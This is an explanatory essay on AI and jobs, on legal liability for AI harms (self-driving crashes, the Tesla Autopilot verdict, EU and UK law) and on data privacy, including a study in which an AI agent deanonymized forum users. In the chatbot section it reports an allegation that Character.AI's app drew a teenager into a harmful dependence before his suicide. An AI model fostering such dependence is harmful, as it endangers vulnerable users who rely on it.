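In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024 to find out who used AI chatbots. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned more, but they already did before chatbots existed. The estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

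Early-career employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did no worse than the others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some had new work such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI.

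In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result using records that run almost a year longer. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then compared later departures from trend at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with those at firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Relative to the non-users, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. The study found no effect on wages.

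The extra year explains some of the disagreement, but even a 6% gap is well outside Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit. Their comparison group may matter more, because about 41% of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had still used a chatbot at work. If chatbots reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace, comparing the two would show little difference. Bonin and colleagues compared early adopters with firms that reported no AI use, which should make an effect easier to see.

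It also makes other differences between the firms more important. A small firm that has already decided not to grow may buy software instead of recruiting, and one that expanded unusually fast after the pandemic would fall below its trend regardless of AI. The much larger decline in exposed occupations makes it less likely that such differences explain all of the job losses, but Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect. They find that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the tendency for more exposed industries to lose employment.

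The American study compares occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within an occupation, so both could be right. If every employer hired fewer junior staff because it expected AI to improve, exposed occupations would shrink, but employers that used AI would look similar to those that didn't. A weak economy that hit the same occupations could produce the same pattern. The evidence that junior hiring fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much of the fall AI caused.

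### More code without more software

Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to code, did double, but only after a developer had used the tool for about nine months. Little changed on the date of the order, and the pull requests did not get smaller, so the developers were probably not just splitting up their work to meet the target. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features. The data could not show whether these bugs were old or came from code that AI had written.

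In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether writing more code led to more finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Interactive coding agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The number of new apps rose moderately across four app marketplaces, but total app use did not rise.

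Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A team that spends two days writing a feature and three days reviewing and testing it can cut five days to three at best, however fast AI writes the code. The people who review and test are still needed, and may be in greater demand. They could still lose their jobs later if customers do not want more software, because an employer may then decide to produce the same amount with fewer people.

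### Choosing a response

The best evidence so far concerns young people whom firms did not hire, but most proposed remedies are for people who have already lost a job.

Retraining is the most popular response, but its record is mixed. The WIA Gold Standard Evaluation, a large randomised trial of US government employment programmes, found that offering jobseekers money for training did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of courses that screen applicants and prepare them for particular industries with employers' help. These courses produced lasting earnings gains of more than 10%, but they served low-wage workers, not graduates who cannot get a first office job. A US law of July 2025 extended federal Pell grants to short job-training courses from July 2026, and Darrell West of the Brookings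 Institution told Xinhua that the new Congress would probably expand training further. Retraining fails if the cause of the fall in hiring is misdiagnosed. A programmer who spends two years training for another occupation may qualify just as software firms start recruiting again, if high interest rates caused the fall. But if AI caused it, the new occupation may be the next one exposed.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. The United States tried it for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of the age limit. Those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme appeared to pay for itself. This is probably the strongest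 evidence for any of the four responses, although it comes from older workers and a different cause of job loss. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let its authority lapse. A version limited to AI would require officials to determine whether AI caused each job loss, which researchers with millions of payroll records have not been able to do. Covering every displaced worker would avoid that problem, but would still not help graduates with no earlier wage to insure.

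Mandatory reporting would improve the evidence but wouldn't directly help anyone. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. For at least the first several months, none said it was. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a broader federal rule, under which large employers would also report jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. Employers would still decide which cause to report, however. A company may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, or keep quiet about AI if it fears a backlash. Regular figures on hiring by age and occupation would be more useful, because researchers could look for the cause themselves.

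Taxes on automation are meant to slow the replacement of workers or raise money for those who lose out. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%, which gives firms a reason to automate even when a machine is hardly better than a person. South Korea reduced a tax credit for automated equipment in 2018. In July 2025 the United States, by contrast, permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it.

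A tax on automation alone is the response most likely to fail if policymakers misjudge why hiring fell. If the cause was remote work or high interest rates, the tax would make useful tools more expensive and bring back few jobs. It could also fall on software that helps workers, since the same chatbot can replace one person's work and assist another's. A general tax on capital raises money whatever the cause and does not require a definition of automation, but it discourages other investment.

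In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) found in an economic model that a robot tax is worthwhile only while the workforce includes people in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. Once they retire, the best rate is zero. The workers who seem most affected by generative AI are in their early twenties and can still change occupation, which weakens this argument for a tax now. The argument would be stronger if AI began to displace experienced staff.

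## Deciding who pays for harm and who may use personal data

People injured by driverless cars can often get compensation, unlike most people who lose jobs to software. People in many countries also have rights against organisations that misuse their data. Brundage listed driverless-car liability and automated surveillance as separate issues, but claimants in both areas face a similar obstacle because they usually have to show what a system did, while its maker or operator holds the evidence.

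### Choosing a defendant

A person injured by an AI system may be able to sue its user, operator, manufacturer or software developer. Uber filled most of these roles in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had written the driving software, modified the Volvo that ran it, and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary.

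The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

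Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and people predictably lose attention when they watch a car drive itself for long periods. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, so no civil court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

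### What each standard rewards

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. It encourages developers to take precautions that a court can recognise, such as testing software before release. But if a carefully tested system still causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, the developer has not been negligent and the injured person bears the loss.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, without proof that it was careless. Suppose a company's delivery robots injure one person every million kilometres despite all reasonable precautions, and each injury costs $500,000. Under negligence, the company owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays an average of 50 cents a kilometre, which gives it a reason to cancel trips worth less than that and to look for better precautions. However, if human couriers pay only when they are careless, strict liability could make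 a robot more expensive than a courier who injures more people. Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the robot caused the injury.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use. A product is defective under the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Under both tests, courts judge the product by what was known when the company made it.

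These tests reward companies for adopting known safety improvements. They work less well when a system has learned the harmful behaviour from data, because an expert may be unable to identify the fault or describe a design that would have avoided it. Claimants therefore often challenge the decisions people made around the software, such as where drivers could use it and what the company said about it.

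### Proving defect and cause

*Benavides v. Tesla* took that approach. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

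Before trial, the judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). The claims about design and warnings went ahead. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains the two main design arguments, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and that it did too little to keep them attentive. McGee's car had temporarily disabled Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, once during the fatal journey. He could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

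Tesla had reason to foresee these risks. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better, according to a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025).

The Chamber's brief argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the missing features were not standard in the industry. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for no reason. That is a fair objection to one of the three features the plaintiffs wanted, but it does not apply to the other two, restricting Autopilot by location and monitoring the driver with a camera. General Motors had offered both in its Super Cruise system since 2017, so an alternative design existed.

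Causation was harder to prove because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of Autopilot, and he might have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that he looked away because he trusted the system. Other cases have failed at an earlier step in the argument. Fortune (2023) reported that in a California trial Tesla won that year, the company argued there was no evidence the driver had switched Autopilot on.

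The best evidence was a package of data the car had sent to Tesla after the crash. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find it. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the data along with proof that Tesla had received it. The judge found that Tesla had been negligent but had not deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025)).

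Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the recording proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee. Both readings are possible, so a jury needed to see the recording. The hacker who recovered the data said he could not do the same after a crash today because Tesla has tightened access.

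### Dividing the loss

The jury put total compensatory damages at about $129 million and held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was therefore about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla did not have to cover his share of the damages, about $86 million. The victims' status as bystanders also mattered. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing.

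Tesla said a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of compensatory damages, which it calculated would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs said the cap was three times all the compensatory damages, or $387 million, so the award would stand (Michigan Public, 2025). In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, with no update since July. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

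Tesla had refused to settle the case for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). It has since settled others, including one over a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine in 2023 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Confidential settlements pay victims sooner, but they leave other claimants with less evidence and fewer rulings to rely on.

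### Moving responsibility away from the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of the argument over who is legally responsible for a self-driving car. Regulators may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The company that obtained the authorisation is then responsible for how the car drives. Prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat with offences such as dangerous driving for what the car does while the system is in control, but that person must take over when the car gives proper notice.

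A separate 2018 law makes the insurer compensate people injured by a car that is driving itself. Victims have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which leaves the dispute over technical evidence to two companies that can afford experts.

Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had immunity under the 2024 Act, because both were supposed to watch the road. The Act does make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think a car can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

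### Europe's new product law

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots. Its resolution suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter, partly because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission did not adopt it.

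In 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring negligence claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

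The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes in a car or over the internet. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under these rules, Tesla's failure to produce the crash data could have led the court to presume the car was defective, whereas the Florida judge refused to go that far without bad faith.

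Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, people generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a state removes this defence. The defence is likely to be important for AI systems whose behaviour surprises their developers.

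The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan by software still depends on other laws. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never released the product or put it into service, which may exclude harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents, some before commercial release, have renewed calls for a European liability law.

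### Chatbots and the American bills

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

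The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider causation. Causation would have been hard to establish, because a suicide may have several causes and the same reply can affect two users very differently. The ruling has encouraged similar claims, but it does not bind other courts.

Congress could settle some of these issues by statute. Two proposals address developers' liability, though neither is law. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A developer could then owe damages for behaviour it neither wanted nor expected, which addresses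 the main weakness of negligence.

### From cameras to face databases

Privacy claimants also need records that someone else holds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires organisations to show that they comply. Organisations need a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", and must collect it for specified purposes. People can ask what an organisation holds on them and seek compensation. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman who was denied a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a meaningful explanation. If the company claimed that explaining would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator.

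Rights are harder to enforce against a company abroad. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photographs from the internet, without the consent of the people in them, so that police could identify a face by searching for matches. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines. In Illinois, where people can sue companies that use their face data without consent, a 2025 settlement gave claimants a 23% stake in Clearview, so their compensation depends partly on how well the company does.

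The EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of photographs for face databases since February 2025. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, so a police force that could not lawfully scan a crowd live might be able to search the recording later.

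### Training data and inference

Companies that train language models collect personal data on a similar scale, although they usually want the text rather than the identities. Meta told European users in 2025 that it would train AI on their public posts unless they objected. A German consumer group sought an injunction, but a court in Cologne accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, had advised in December 2024 that companies could lawfully rely on legitimate interest if the training was necessary and people's rights did not outweigh that interest. It also warned that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

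Controlling what data goes into a model does not stop people from using it to work out private information. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their anonymous writing in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew, removed direct identifiers from the profiles, and gave the remaining text to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The same work could take a human investigator hours. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so more secretive people may be harder to find.

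Consent offers little protection when several posts together identify someone whom no single post would. A person may agree to publish a complaint about a train, a remark about a former employer and a photograph of a dog without agreeing to reveal who they are. The forum's stated purpose doesn't help either, because whoever makes the inference may have no connection with the forum.

Regulators reply that an inference about an identifiable person is itself personal data, so whoever makes it needs a legal basis. The Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in 2022, when it held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation deserved the protection given to sensitive data. This closes the gap in law, but a victim may never learn that anyone made the inference. Requiring special protection for every text that might reveal something sensitive would also cover a great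 deal of ordinary writing.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR. The changes, which need the agreement of Parliament and the member states, would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the second change in February 2026, saying it would narrow the definition of personal data too far. If a cheap AI agent can identify most of the people in a supposedly anonymous collection of posts, a company will find it harder to argue that it has no such means.
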